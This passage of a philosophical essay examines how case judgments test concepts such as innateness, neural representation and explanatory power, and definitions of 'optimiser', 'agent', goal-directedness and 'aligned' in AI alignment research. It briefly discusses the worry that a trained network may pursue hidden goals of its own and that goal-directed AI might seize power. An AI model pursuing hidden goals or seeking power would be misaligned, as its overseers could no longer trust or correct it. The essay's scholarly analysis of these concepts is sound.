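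Bach is right that the requirement is general, but the two tasks allow different amounts of feedback. A philosopher who presents a theory also gives reasons for it, so a critic can show her that a step does not follow or that two of her claims contradict each other. She can get this feedback promptly, even from a critic who does not share her opinions, though it does not establish whether the theory is true. If she gives only a verdict on a case, a critic can check only whether she has read the story correctly. Bach's reply therefore defends philosophers who argue for their verdicts, as Deutsch and Cappelen say philosophers do, better than it defends those who trust trained intuition.

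### Testing expertise in a young field

The feedback condition applies to any young field whose researchers have to judge unusual cases, for example when they decide whether an AI system's behaviour is deceptive. Years of experience in such a field are weak evidence of good judgment if the only feedback researchers get is their colleagues' opinions. Their skill may also fail to carry over to new cases. *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* uses evidence that expertise is brittle to argue against the idea that philosophers have a reasoning skill that works in every subject.

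Researchers can sometimes create feedback by turning a verdict into a prediction. Someone who denies that a thermostat is an agent may mean that it will not look for another way to warm the room if the heater fails. She can disconnect the heater and see whether it does. Over many devices, she would learn how well her use of "agent" predicts what they do, though not whether it is the right word.

A test of expertise in such a field should compare experienced researchers with equally educated newcomers, on cases that neither group has seen. The experimenters should vary the order and wording at random and include some cases whose answers they know independently, perhaps because they built the device. To show expertise, the experienced researchers would have to be more accurate than the newcomers on the cases with known answers and less affected by order and wording on the rest. Agreement among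 them would not be enough, since they could have learned the same answers from one another.

Such a test would need many participants or many cases. Suppose the order changes newcomers' answers by 20 percentage points and experienced researchers' by 10. If each person judged only one case, the experimenters would need roughly 1,500 experienced researchers and as many newcomers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A young field may not have that many people, so each participant would have to judge dozens of cases.

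## What disagreement about cases reveals about a concept

Researchers who test whether some people judge cases better than others assume that the cases have right answers. Some cases may have none, because the concept is vague, because one word has several senses, or because the concept combines properties that don't always occur together. Restrictionists cite variation in verdicts as a reason not to rely on those verdicts. An explicator can instead treat the variation as a sign of a problem with the concept and try to identify that problem.

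The right response to disagreement depends on what people's verdicts vary with. If their answers change with the story that came before the case, we learn little about the concept. If a detail of the case changes their answers, that detail matters to them. Disagreement that remains when the details stay the same is harder to interpret.

### Three properties behind "innate"

The best example of a bundled concept is innateness. *The Vernacular Concept of Innateness* (Griffiths, Machery and Linquist, 2008) reports a study in which people with little knowledge of biology read realistic stories about how birds come to sing as they do. The study examined how three properties of a song affect whether people call it innate.

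- **Fixity:** the song develops in the same way whatever the bird's surroundings.
- **Typicality:** the song is normal for the species.
- **Teleology:** the song has a purpose, such as attracting mates.

Innateness and universality often go together, but either can occur without the other. A person's blood group is fixed before birth, but it varies from person to person. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, but we learn this from experience.

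Each property can be present or absent, so there are eight possible combinations, and an experimenter can find out what each property contributes by writing a story for each combination. If "innate" simply meant fixed, typicality and purpose would make no difference to people's answers once they knew whether the song was fixed. If the concept combines all three, each property should make people more willing to call the song innate even when the other two stay the same. Shepherd and Justus base their claim that the everyday notion combines all three on this research, though the three need not count equally.

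Griffiths and colleagues argue that this explains why philosophers' definitions of innateness are attractive but keep meeting convincing counterexamples. Suppose a philosopher defines innate traits as fixed ones. Her definition fits most familiar examples, because most traits that people call innate have all three properties. But when a critic describes a fixed trait that is unusual in its species and does nothing useful, many readers hesitate to call it innate. A definition based on typicality would also fit most familiar examples and meet similar counterexamples, and no definition based on a single property could satisfy everyone.

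The researchers concluded that these definitions lose their appeal as accounts of the ordinary concept and as explications for science. Griffiths and Machery have also argued that innateness is a folk notion that obstructs inquiry. For example, evidence that every male of a bird species sings the same song does not show that a young bird would sing it without hearing it first. The word "innate" makes it easy to infer the second claim from the first, a mistake biologists can avoid by reporting the two properties separately.

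Khalidi (2009) replies in *Should we eliminate the innate?* that Griffiths and Machery criticised the wrong account, the view that innate traits are those whose development resists changes in the environment. Khalidi prefers to say that a mental capacity is innate if the environment triggers it, which roughly means that the capacity is much richer than the experience that sets it off. A defender could also argue that the properties cluster reliably in mental traits, even if they don't in other biological traits. A single word for the cluster would then be useful, as "Piscis" was to zoologists, because finding one property would give a reason to expect the others.

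This reply is good, but nobody can assess it by asking people whether birdsong is innate. People's verdicts can show which properties the concept combines, but only research on animals and minds can show whether those properties occur together in nature. The study therefore gives scientists a reason to check before they use the word, but a stronger conclusion needs other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* treats the concept as sound because researchers keep using it, but this gives the defenders little support, since people can keep using a muddled word for a long time.

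A muddled concept does not explain every scientific dispute about innateness, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* gives five diagnoses of these disputes, only one of which is that the concept is muddled. Another is that scientists really disagree about whether people acquire certain mental abilities through special-purpose or general learning mechanisms, a dispute that careful definitions would not end.

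### Putting cases to scientists

Scientists may have sharper concepts than the public. In 2004 Karola Stotz and Paul Griffiths reported studies of what biologists mean by "gene". According to *Experimental philosophy of science*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, almost all their questions were about which things count as genes, and why. The answer can be unclear. Some cells join copies of two separate stretches of DNA into one message for one protein. Someone interested in the protein may count one gene there, and someone mapping the chromosome may count two.

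C. Kenneth Waters objected in the same year that polling scientists cannot test competing philosophical analyses of gene concepts. He is plainly wrong if an analysis is supposed to say how biologists would answer a questionnaire. His objection has more force if an analysis is supposed to explain how the concept works in their research, because a biologist who never needs to count genes can do excellent work with the concept and still have no settled answer about how to count them.

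The same issue has arisen over "representation", a term neuroscientists use when they say, for example, that activity in part of the brain represents faces. For *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), Favela and Machery sent 14,338 recruitment emails, though university servers blocked many of them, and advertised on blogs and mailing lists. Although 736 people completed the survey, the analysis after exclusions covered about 180 neuroscientists, 160 psychologists and 180 philosophers, judging by the published statistics.

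Participants read about invented experiments in which researchers recorded a brain's response to pictures of faces and houses, mostly in the fusiform face area, a region involved in recognising faces. They then rated six descriptions of the response from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Two descriptions were causal (the brain responds to the stimulus, and the brain processes it). One was that the brain's activity carries information about the stimulus. The other three implied that the activity stands for something, as a word or a map does: it represents the stimulus, is about it, or identifies it.

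Everyone completed four studies in random order, and three of them compared two versions of a story.

| Study | What the researchers varied or added | Effect on "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Response of one neuron or of a whole brain area | Very little |
| 2 | Area responds only to faces, or to houses as well | Clear for psychologists, uncertain for neuroscientists |
| 3 | Response merely accompanies faces, or also plays a part in a wider network | No detectable effect |
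| 4 | A face area responds once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject "misrepresents" |

Participants generally accepted the causal and informational descriptions. The average answer on "represents" was close to "neither agree nor disagree", although a very large majority had said that cognition involves representations. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, finds it odd to call the wide use of this word "mainstream representationalism" when it is unclear what the people who use it are committed to.

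The answers clustered around the middle, so the average did not hide two camps, one strongly for "represents" and one strongly against. Respondents from the three disciplines also answered similarly, so the result is not explained by neuroscientists and psychologists meaning different things. Favela and Machery interpret the answers as uncertainty about what a brain response must be like to count as a representation.

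*Precis* (2024) concludes that the concept of representation is unclear, because participants were unsure when to apply it, and separately that it is confused, because they did not distinguish representations from natural signs. Natural signs, such as smoke as a sign of fire or tree rings as a sign of a tree's age, cannot be mistaken, but a map can. Most philosophers who write about representation agree that whatever can represent can also misrepresent, so someone who accepts representations in the brain but no misrepresentations seems to have missed part of the concept.

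The evidence for confusion is the weaker of the two. Someone who doubts that a brain area represents faces has no reason to say that it misrepresents a house. A commenter on the *Precis* suggested that scientists may want to know much more about a brain area before calling its response a mistake, and the reply conceded that the data could not rule this out. The order of the studies is also a problem. About a quarter of the participants had already read, in the second study, about a face area that regularly responds to houses, which gave them some reason to think that such a response is not an error.

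The third study's result also has an innocent explanation. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, point out that neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as light, which is why we see flashes when we press on our eyes. Scientists nevertheless say that these neurons represent light, because that is the response connected with vision, so function seems to matter to scientists. Participants who knew what the fusiform face area does may have assumed a function even when the story left it out, and then they would have had the same information in both versions.

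### Whether an unclear concept needs repair

In 2023 Favela and Machery offered a choice between reforming the concept of representation and eliminating it. Reformers would have to specify how a representation depends on what it represents and how the brain uses it. Favela and Machery argued that some disputes cannot end without such a specification. For instance, parts of the brain that control movement sometimes become active when people think about concepts, and neuroscientists disagree about whether this activity is part of the concept or a side effect. By 2024 they doubted that either remedy would work, because scientists take little notice of philosophers' proposals about the word and use it too widely to give it up. Favela and Machery added the option of living with an imprecise concept, as biologists have done with "gene", because imprecision can help people in different disciplines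 to share a term.

Richmond (2023), in a *Commentary* on the study, objects to inferring that a concept needs reform because people are unsure which cases fall under it. That inference assumes that a concept is useful to science only if it separates the things that fall under it from those that do not. Yet researchers who study disinformation borrow models from the study of viruses, and engineers apply the theory of fluids to traffic. A survey asking those engineers whether traffic is a fluid would miss the point of their work.

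Richmond is right that Favela and Machery did not measure usefulness, but his comparison only partly defends the concept of representation. An engineer can treat traffic as a fluid without claiming that it is one, whereas many neuroscientists do claim to have found an area that represents faces, and their colleagues dispute such claims. What counts as a representation matters in those disputes, even if the concept also guides research in other ways.

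*Experimental philosophy of science* proposes a more direct test of a concept's usefulness, modelled on the work of the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. In 2010 she described a simple system to some people by what its parts were for and to others by how it worked, then asked what caused what. The two groups seemed to reason with different notions of causation. An experimenter could similarly prompt some neuroscientists to think of a brain area as representing faces and others to think of it only as responding to them, and compare their predictions. If the first group predicted no better, the concept of representation would have failed a test of its usefulness.

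Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend the ambiguity. They argue that neuroscientists want representations to explain abilities such as memory and perception, but do not yet know what form a successful explanation will take. It could involve single neurons, networks or processes over time, and a strict definition now might exclude the right answer. A commenter on their post asked how scientists will recognise success if they cannot say what they are looking for. They can probably recognise some successes, such as predicting from a recording what a person will remember. But the defence would be more convincing if the ambiguity shrank as the explanations improved, which could be checked by repeating the survey in ten years.

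### Choosing between exact definitions

Besides revealing a muddle, judgments about cases can help philosophers choose between exact definitions. Several philosophers have used probability theory to define coherence, the degree to which pieces of information fit together, and Shepherd and Justus note that these philosophers test their definitions against intuitions. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann described three sets of information about an imagined situation and conjectured, without doing any empirical research, that most experimental subjects would rank one set above the other two.

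Jonah Schupbach did run such an experiment in 2011, on explanatory power, which is how well a hypothesis explains some evidence. Participants knew the mixture of black and white balls in each of two urns but not which urn the balls they saw came from. They rated how well each hypothesis about the urn explained the draws. Schupbach compared the ratings with the values that rival definitions gave, and a definition he had proposed with Jan Sprenger fitted best. It says that the power of a hypothesis *h* to explain evidence *e* is

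[P(*h* | *e*) − P(*h* | not *e*)] / [P(*h* | *e*) + P(*h* | not *e*)],

where P(*h* | *e*) is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The value runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if the evidence makes no difference to the hypothesis.

People's ratings of how well hypotheses explain something can support one definition of explanatory power over another. Suppose, for example, that three quarters of the balls in urn A and three eighths of those in urn B are black, that a coin toss has decided which urn to use, and that the first ball drawn is black. The probability that the urn is A is then 2/3, and it would have been 2/7 if the ball had been white. The formula gives A an explanatory power of 0.40 and B −0.36, so A's success in explaining the black ball is slightly greater than B's failure. Karl Popper's older measure, [P(*e* | *h*) − P(*e*)] / [P(*e* | *h*) + P(*e*)], gives 0.14 and −0.20,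 so B's failure is greater.

Ratings can support one definition only over the others tested, and only for the kind of case that people rated. Cases about balls and urns leave out much of what makes explanation puzzling. For example, a flagpole's shadow can make the pole's height certain without explaining it. A formula that contains only probabilities cannot distinguish making something certain from explaining it, so it can grade only hypotheses that we already accept as explanations. Shepherd and Justus would judge a formal definition by what it helps people achieve, not by its agreement with intuition. Schupbach's result shows which formula best describes how people rate explanations, but scientists still have to test which formula would help them choose better hypotheses.

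### Telling noise, ambiguity and disagreement apart

Suppose 60 of 100 people say a certain song is innate and 40 say it is not. They may disagree because some answered carelessly, because they mean different things by "innate", because they mean the same thing but disagree about the song, or because the song is a borderline case. Experimenters can tell these explanations apart by asking the same people again, changing one feature of the case at a time, and asking people to put the claim in their own words. Researchers could use the same methods on words like "deceptive" when they label what AI systems do.

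| Explanation of the split | Same question some weeks later | One feature changed | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Many people switch | No steady effect | Often misses details of the story |
| Ambiguity | Most repeat their answer | Different people respond to different features | Differs between people |
| Real disagreement | Most repeat their answer | Most people respond to the same features | Similar, but the answers still differ |
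| Borderline case | Some switch, though rarely on clear cases | Answers shift as the case becomes clearer | Similar, with signs of doubt |

Asking people about the same case twice helps measure the noise in their answers. If everybody had a settled opinion, nearly all 100 people would give the same answer both times. If each person instead had a 60% chance of saying yes each time, only about 52% would repeat their answer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), although the overall split would look about the same both times. But a high rate of repetition does not show why people repeat their answers. They may remember what they said, or have misread the story in the same way twice.

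Changing one feature at a time shows what the answers depend on, but group averages can hide an ambiguity. Suppose that half the participants use "innate" for fixed traits and half for typical ones, and that each person rates a song 6 if it has the property she cares about and 2 if it does not. A song with only one of the properties then averages 4, a song with both averages 6, and a song with neither averages 2. The averages would be the same if everyone had a single concept that combined both properties and rated songs with only one of them 4. To tell these possibilities apart, the experimenter has to look at individual answers, and preferably have each person judge all the versions. Favela and Machery checked for two camps for the same reason.

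This design also does not show whether a feature influences a verdict because it belongs to the concept or because people treat it as evidence of another feature that does. Readers who are not fully convinced that a song is fixed may become more confident when they hear that every male sings it. Typicality would then raise the ratings even if "innate" meant only "fixed". Asking participants afterwards whether a bird raised in silence would sing the song would help distinguish these possibilities.

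Paraphrases can uncover an ambiguity even when everyone gives the same answer. Inman Harvey, a critic of the concept of representation, commented on the *Precis* that two scientists may both say that cognition involves representations, though one uses representations to explain cognition and the other thinks representations still need to be explained. Neither would notice how deeply they disagree. Another commenter noticed that "about faces" is also ambiguous, since someone who recognises a zebra has a thought about that zebra and not about zebras in general.

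People are not always good at saying what they mean. When the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones interviewed scientists about models, one told her that a model is "the way you set up a problem for investigation". This fails as a definition, but it shows a good deal about how that scientist works. Participants may also make up a paraphrase only when asked for one, so it may not show what guided their verdicts.

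Once the paraphrases are known, people who disagree can try to state their dispute without the contested word. Two biologists who cannot agree on whether a song is innate can ask each other whether a bird raised in silence would sing it. If they agree about that and about everything else they would expect of the bird, their dispute was only about the word. If they do not, they can raise a bird in silence and see. This test works less well for Gettier's Smith, because people who disagree about whether he knows can agree about the coins, his evidence and his luck. Whether they still have anything but usage to settle depends on whether their judgments are evidence about the word, the concept or knowledge itself, and none of the three designs can show which.

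## Examples used to define optimisers, agents and aligned systems

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, also argue about which cases fall under a word, but they seldom survey people about them. One researcher proposes a definition of "optimiser" or "agent", another describes an object that the definition misclassifies, and the discussion continues in the comments under a blog post.

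### The bottle cap and the liver

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan was concerned that engineers may train a neural network to choose actions that score well on their measure, without realising that the network itself searches for actions that score well on a measure of its own. The two measures may agree during training but diverge later. Filan wanted a definition of optimisation that would let people find such a search by reading the program before running it.

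Filan argued against definitions on which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or acted randomly. His first counterexample is a lid screwed onto a bottle of water. Without the lid, much less water would stay in the bottle, so by these definitions the lid optimises the amount of water inside. Filan judged that it does not, because it is just a rigid object designed by someone who wanted the water to stay in.

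Filan admitted that Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the definition handles this example. On that version, a thing is not an optimiser if it has a simpler description, and "rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler. Filan therefore added the example of his own liver, which is hard to describe. If it stopped working he would earn nothing, so his bank balance is far higher than it would be without a working liver. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

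These cases show that the condition is not sufficient for optimisation. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argued that it is not necessary either, using a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt invented to discuss moral responsibility. Alice decides by herself to kill Bob, while somebody stands ready to make her do it if she wavers. She could not have avoided killing him, but she still seems responsible. Similarly, suppose a robot works all day to keep a greenhouse warm, and a second robot is ready to take over if it breaks down. The greenhouse would have been just as warm without the first robot, so by the definition the first robot is not optimising the temperature, although it seems to be.

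Commenters on the first post suggested repairs. One noted that optimisers produced both the lid and the liver, and proposed calling such things "downstream" from an optimiser. Filan thought this relevant, but replied that the wording would put natural selection downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. Another commenter proposed that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and choose between them in a way that tends to improve it. This excludes the lid, which senses nothing, and the liver as an optimiser of bank accounts, since it senses only blood. It might include the bubbles in boiling water, if they count as having the option of moving elsewhere, and the commenter was content to leave that case open.

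Filan later wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced a definition that met his counterexamples and also referred to how a system works inside. *Defining optimization*, an undated research page, reports that no formal definition is accepted and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". Their confidence is reasonable for the lid, but the liver is a harder case. Someone could say that the liver does optimise its owner's bank balance, as one of very many things it helps to keep up, and Filan replies only that another description seems more right. The verdict that the liver does not optimise the balance is easier to defend if we ask what would happen if a thief emptied the account. The liver would do nothing different, whereas its owner would try to get the money back.

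### What returns to its course

*The ground of optimization* (Flint 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger set of starting configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. Mathematicians who study changing systems call such a target an attractor. Alex Flint tested the definition on a long list of cases.

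| Case | Optimising system? | What happens after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | It rolls back towards the bottom |
| Program that finds the square root of two | Yes | It corrects an estimate that someone has overwritten |
| People building a house in a sealed chamber | Yes | They replace walls that vanish overnight |
| Tree | Yes | It goes on growing upwards after losing some bark |
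| Billiard balls in motion | No | Moving one ball changes where the balls come to rest |
| Satellite | No | It does not return to its old orbit |

The program starts from a guess *x* and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (*x*² − 2)². From a guess of 1, the first step takes it to 1.004, and later steps bring it as close to the square root of two (about 1.414) as the computer can represent. The program does not get there from every first guess, although Flint writes that any number will do. From −1 it settles on minus the square root of two, from 0 it never moves, and from 100 each step overshoots further than the last. This is compatible with the definition, which requires only a broad range of starting points, and Flint stresses that every such range has limits.

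Flint's definition does not count a bottle with a lid as an optimising system, because the lid does not bring water back once it has spilled. He classifies whole systems instead of looking for a separate engine that does the optimising. A person who replaces lost money may therefore be part of an optimising system for a bank balance, but the definition does not require us to credit the liver or any other organ with the optimising. This avoids wrongly calling the liver an optimiser, but Filan wanted to know whether one particular component, the trained network, was an optimiser. Flint does offer a way to describe how far a system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on. The division is clear for a robot moving a vase, but we cannot say which part of a tree is optimising which.

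Some verdicts also depend on how we describe the case. A satellite in a low orbit does not return to that orbit after a push, but the thin air slows it until it falls. If we take the target to be wreckage on the ground, the satellite behaves much like the ball in the valley. Many people would say that a ball rolling downhill is not optimising anything. Flint counts it as a weak case of optimisation, since a robot guarding the ball could also get it past a barrier. He treats optimisation as a matter of degree and keeps the definition even though it conflicts with a common verdict about weak cases. Carnap would have allowed this if the wider concept was useful enough.

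### Goals and new circumstances

Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) describes two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out its best move from the rules, and the other looks up each position in a giant table of moves. They make the same moves, yet only the first seems to be trying to win. Shah explained the difference by what would happen if the rules changed so that three in a row lost the game. The first would still play perfectly, while the second would lose to almost anyone. He suggested that a system is goal-directed if some goal lets us predict its behaviour in new circumstances.

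This led him to a problem about what counts as a goal. An agent that always picks an action beginning with the letter A chooses the action that scores best on a measure, but it does not seem goal-directed. Humans often do seem goal-directed, though no single goal in the brain determines their actions. So choosing the highest-scoring action is neither sufficient nor necessary for being goal-directed. A looser definition, on which a system is goal-directed if we can describe it as maximising some quantity, excludes nothing, because we can always invent a quantity that is 1 if the system does exactly what it does and 0 otherwise. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument from this point technically sound, but finds a connection between the two ideas that he missed.

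Shah also doubted his own evidence. People once explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods, and stopped when they understood the weather. Perhaps we likewise attribute goals to a program because we do not know how it works. If so, the judgment that it is pursuing a goal reflects our ignorance, and anyone who infers from it that a very intelligent program will seize power is arguing from ignorance. This explanation cannot cover every case. Filan, replying to a commenter with a similar view, said that even if he understood a particular learning algorithm down to the physics, it would still seem to him to be optimising.

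Shah revised another of his verdicts. He had held that an agent is not itself goal-directed if it only seems so because it is looking at some other agent. A commenter asked in what sense doing what someone else likes is not a goal. Shah came to broadly agree, though he still thought the difference between having such a goal and having other goals was important.

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman collected intuitions of this sort from the literature and turned them into tests for any proposed definition. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses their list of five properties:

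- Not everything can count as a goal.
- Attributing a goal to the system helps people to explain and predict what it does.
- The system adapts when its surroundings change.
- It takes account of the long-term consequences of its actions.
- The more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it achieves its goal.

The fourth property shows the weakness of this method. Nearly all writers on AI risk require far-sightedness, but psychologists and philosophers who discuss goal-directed behaviour seldom do, and most of them would count a squirrel running for a nut as goal-directed. Writers on AI risk think mainly about machines that might plan for years, and their intuitions may reflect this. The list therefore combines what one research community needs from the word with what people generally mean by it. Someone assessing the arguments about AI risk could reasonably start from those arguments instead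 and ask which properties a machine must have for their conclusions to follow. A definition based on those properties could include far-sightedness without implying that squirrels lack goals.

### Prediction and experiment

Daniel Dennett defined a believer as any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them, whatever is going on inside it. He called this method of prediction the intentional stance, and distinguished it from predicting what a thing will do from its physics or from what its parts are designed to do. Nobody could work out a chess program's next move from the electric currents in the computer, but we can predict that it will save its queen if it can. Dennett's definition does not depend on whether a thing strikes us as an agent, and he was willing to apply it to thermostats.

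On this view, the dispute about the thermostat is partly about how much we gain by describing it this way, and we gain very little. But the view needs a standard for "predict well". Filan objected that such a definition fails for someone who has the program's code and can calculate its behaviour step by step. A defender can reply that the calculation may take far more effort than reasoning from the goal, but must then say how much accuracy is worth how much effort. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues made a related idea exact by comparing how well goals and mechanical rules explained a path in a simple simulated world. Their method classified a path straight to one place as an agent's and a path that ran in circles as a device's.

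In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) saw two faults in that approach. If a system only ever makes one choice between two options, its behaviour is so short to describe that a goal cannot make the description shorter. The approach also looks only at what a system actually does, so it may classify a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This excludes the rock, which would be no different if the pipe were wider.

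They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, 0.30. Now suppose that an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The two chances change places, and a mouse that is after cheese will start going left. It should also start going left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side. By making such changes and recording which of them alter the mouse's rule for choosing,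 the experimenter can work out which variable is a decision and what the decision is for. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm for this and prove that it is correct under certain assumptions.

Whether Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent depends on what the system includes. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most programs that learn by trial and error. The training process is an agent, but the program it produces usually isn't, because its rules for acting are fixed. This improves on arguing about whether a thermostat is an agent, since people who disagree may be thinking of different systems, and an experiment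 can show which of these would adapt.

Kenton and colleagues still rely on some judgments about cases. They count it in their method's favour that it recognises humans, perhaps the clearest examples of agents, and they use the judgment about the rock against a rival. But they don't require a judgment about every case. They let the obvious cases constrain the definition and accept what it implies for the thermostat.

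### Measuring goals in language models

These ideas are harder to apply to a language model. Its internal settings are usually fixed once training ends, like those of the frozen programs. But if someone tells it in a message that a command now deletes files instead of saving them, it may choose another command. Whether that counts as adapting depends on whether we treat the message as news of a change in the world or simply as a new input.

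Tom Everitt, who had worked on the causal definition, took a more direct approach with other colleagues in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They defined goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards a goal it has been given. They estimated each model's capabilities from subtasks and compared them with its performance on the full task. If a model's subtask results imply that it could complete 80% of certain tasks and it completes 60%, it is not fully goal-directed, while a weaker model that completes 50% when it could manage no more is fully goal-directed. By this measure, most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed, and encouraging them in the instructions made only a moderate difference. More recent models may well score differently.

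The measure depends on knowing the goal, which the experimenters supplied. It does not show whether a model has goals that nobody gave it, which was Filan's worry. Researchers have to infer such goals from behaviour or look for them in the model's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examined the assumptions behind both approaches and concluded that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

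Some measurements would still be useful if their conclusion were correct. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are correct. Similarly, a researcher could report how well a stated goal predicts a model's behaviour compared with a stated alternative. Physicists have an exact rule for converting one speed into the other, but nobody has one for converting a score on one proposed goal into a score on another. Until someone finds one, two laboratories could measure the same model and disagree about how goal-directed it is without either making a mistake.

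### What "aligned" excludes

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018) defines an AI system as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. The paper relies on the case of an assistant that buys a woman apples because it thinks she likes them, when in fact she prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what she wanted. The definition concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned system can also misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a harmful side effect.

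The case shows which of two things Christiano means by "aligned", in the way that Carnap recommended we identify a concept before replacing it. It would be weak evidence that everybody means the same thing. A shopper who gets the wrong fruit from a machine every week may well say that it is not aligned with what she wants, and she is right if "aligned" describes results. Christiano uses the word more narrowly to separate the problem of getting a system to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right. The two problems may need different remedies, since better information about fruit would help his assistant but not a system that was not trying to get her what she liked.

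He admitted that the definition is imprecise, in part because it is unclear how to apply ideas such as motive to an AI system, so the difficulties about goals return here. Flint's definition cannot distinguish the mistaken assistant from one that does not care, because it concerns only where a system ends up, and both assistants leave apples in the kitchen. An experimenter might tell the assistant about the oranges and see whether it changes its shopping, which is the kind of test Kenton and colleagues propose.

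In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explicitly treat choosing a definition as conceptual engineering. They compare three accounts of which research belongs to the field of AI safety. The first, which they defend, includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. The second includes only research on catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third only work that uses the methods of safety engineering. They think many researchers would accept the first account if asked but often act as though one of the others were true, for example by treating research on biased algorithms as marginal.

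Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge the three accounts by two purposes. A concept of AI safety should explain why the standard examples of such research belong together, and it should help to reduce harm. They argue that the second account serves the first purpose badly, because most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing systems and has no special connection with catastrophe. The third excludes theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power. The argument still depends on case judgments, since it requires agreement that these are standard examples. But they expect a good concept to classify some cases in surprising ways, and they do not treat a surprising classification as a refutation.

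For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community organised around each account. They argue that a community that ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent will do better than one that excludes some projects in advance. This is convincing if people estimate the harm accurately. They also observe that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. If so, a community that excludes no projects might favour such work more than it deserves, and a separate field for catastrophic risks could correct the bias. They reply that research on catastrophes will get priority anyway if it deserves it, though they suspect that it does not prevent more harm than other work. So the choice between the concepts depends partly on facts about harms and institutions, which neither side can settle by thinking about examples.

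### Unexamined cases and suggestive names

Bottle caps, rocks and trees are a tiny sample of the things to which a definition of "agent" might apply. Philosophers similarly test definitions of what it is for one event to cause another on small stories, such as one in which two children throw stones at a bottle and one stone arrives first. In *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (2010), Clark Glymour and colleagues objected that intuitions about such stories cover an infinitesimal fraction of the possible cases and that stories with more causes raise new puzzles.

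The number of possible patterns of dependence grows quickly with the number of events. Suppose an outcome depends on two events, each of which either happens or does not. There are four combinations of events, and the outcome may or may not follow each of them, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. With three events there are 256, with four 65,536, and with five more than four billion. Many patterns are trivial or differ only in which event we name first, but a definition that fits a few dozen small stories has still passed very few of the possible tests.

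The objection counts against confidence in a definition that has survived its tests so far, though it does not weaken counterexamples. Someone who is improving a concept can reply that it only needs to work for the cases people will meet. This is a good answer for "fish", but a definition of "agent" for AI safety has to work for machines that nobody has built. The theorems of Kenton and colleagues cover every system that meets their assumptions, however many variables it has, so nobody needs to check the algorithm case by case. But the theorems show only that the algorithm finds what the definition describes, not that the definition picks out the machines we ought to worry about.

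Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gave a different warning in *Dreams of AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that people in his field rely on suggestive names in place of arguments. "Reward" is an example. When a program learns by trial and error, a number sets how much training strengthens the tendencies behind what the program has just done. Because we call the number a reward, it seems obvious that the trained program will want more of it. If we called it an update size, we would notice that this claim needs an argument.

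The same can happen with a carefully defined word. A reader who learns that AI systems are optimising systems may feel that they are dangerous. But a ball in a valley is also an optimising system in Flint's sense, so any danger must come from something else, such as the range of obstacles the system can overcome.

One could answer Turner by writing down what a name leads people to expect and checking each expectation separately. This is better than using only neutral words, because a good name reminds people of inferences that do carry over, as calling an animal a fish leads us to expect gills. For "agent" in the causal sense, at least one expectation fails. People tend to think that something that is not an agent will not pursue anything, but a frozen program that is not an agent by this definition may still keep doing whatever its training fitted it to do. Kenton and colleagues therefore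 say that anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour should often count the training process as part of the system.

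## What people say when asked whether an AI lies or intends

Unlike researchers who define "agent", most people who complain that a chatbot lied to them have no definition in mind. To find out how they use words like "lie", experimental philosophers have run vignette studies that compare a machine with a person who does the same thing.

### A receptionist who says the manager is out

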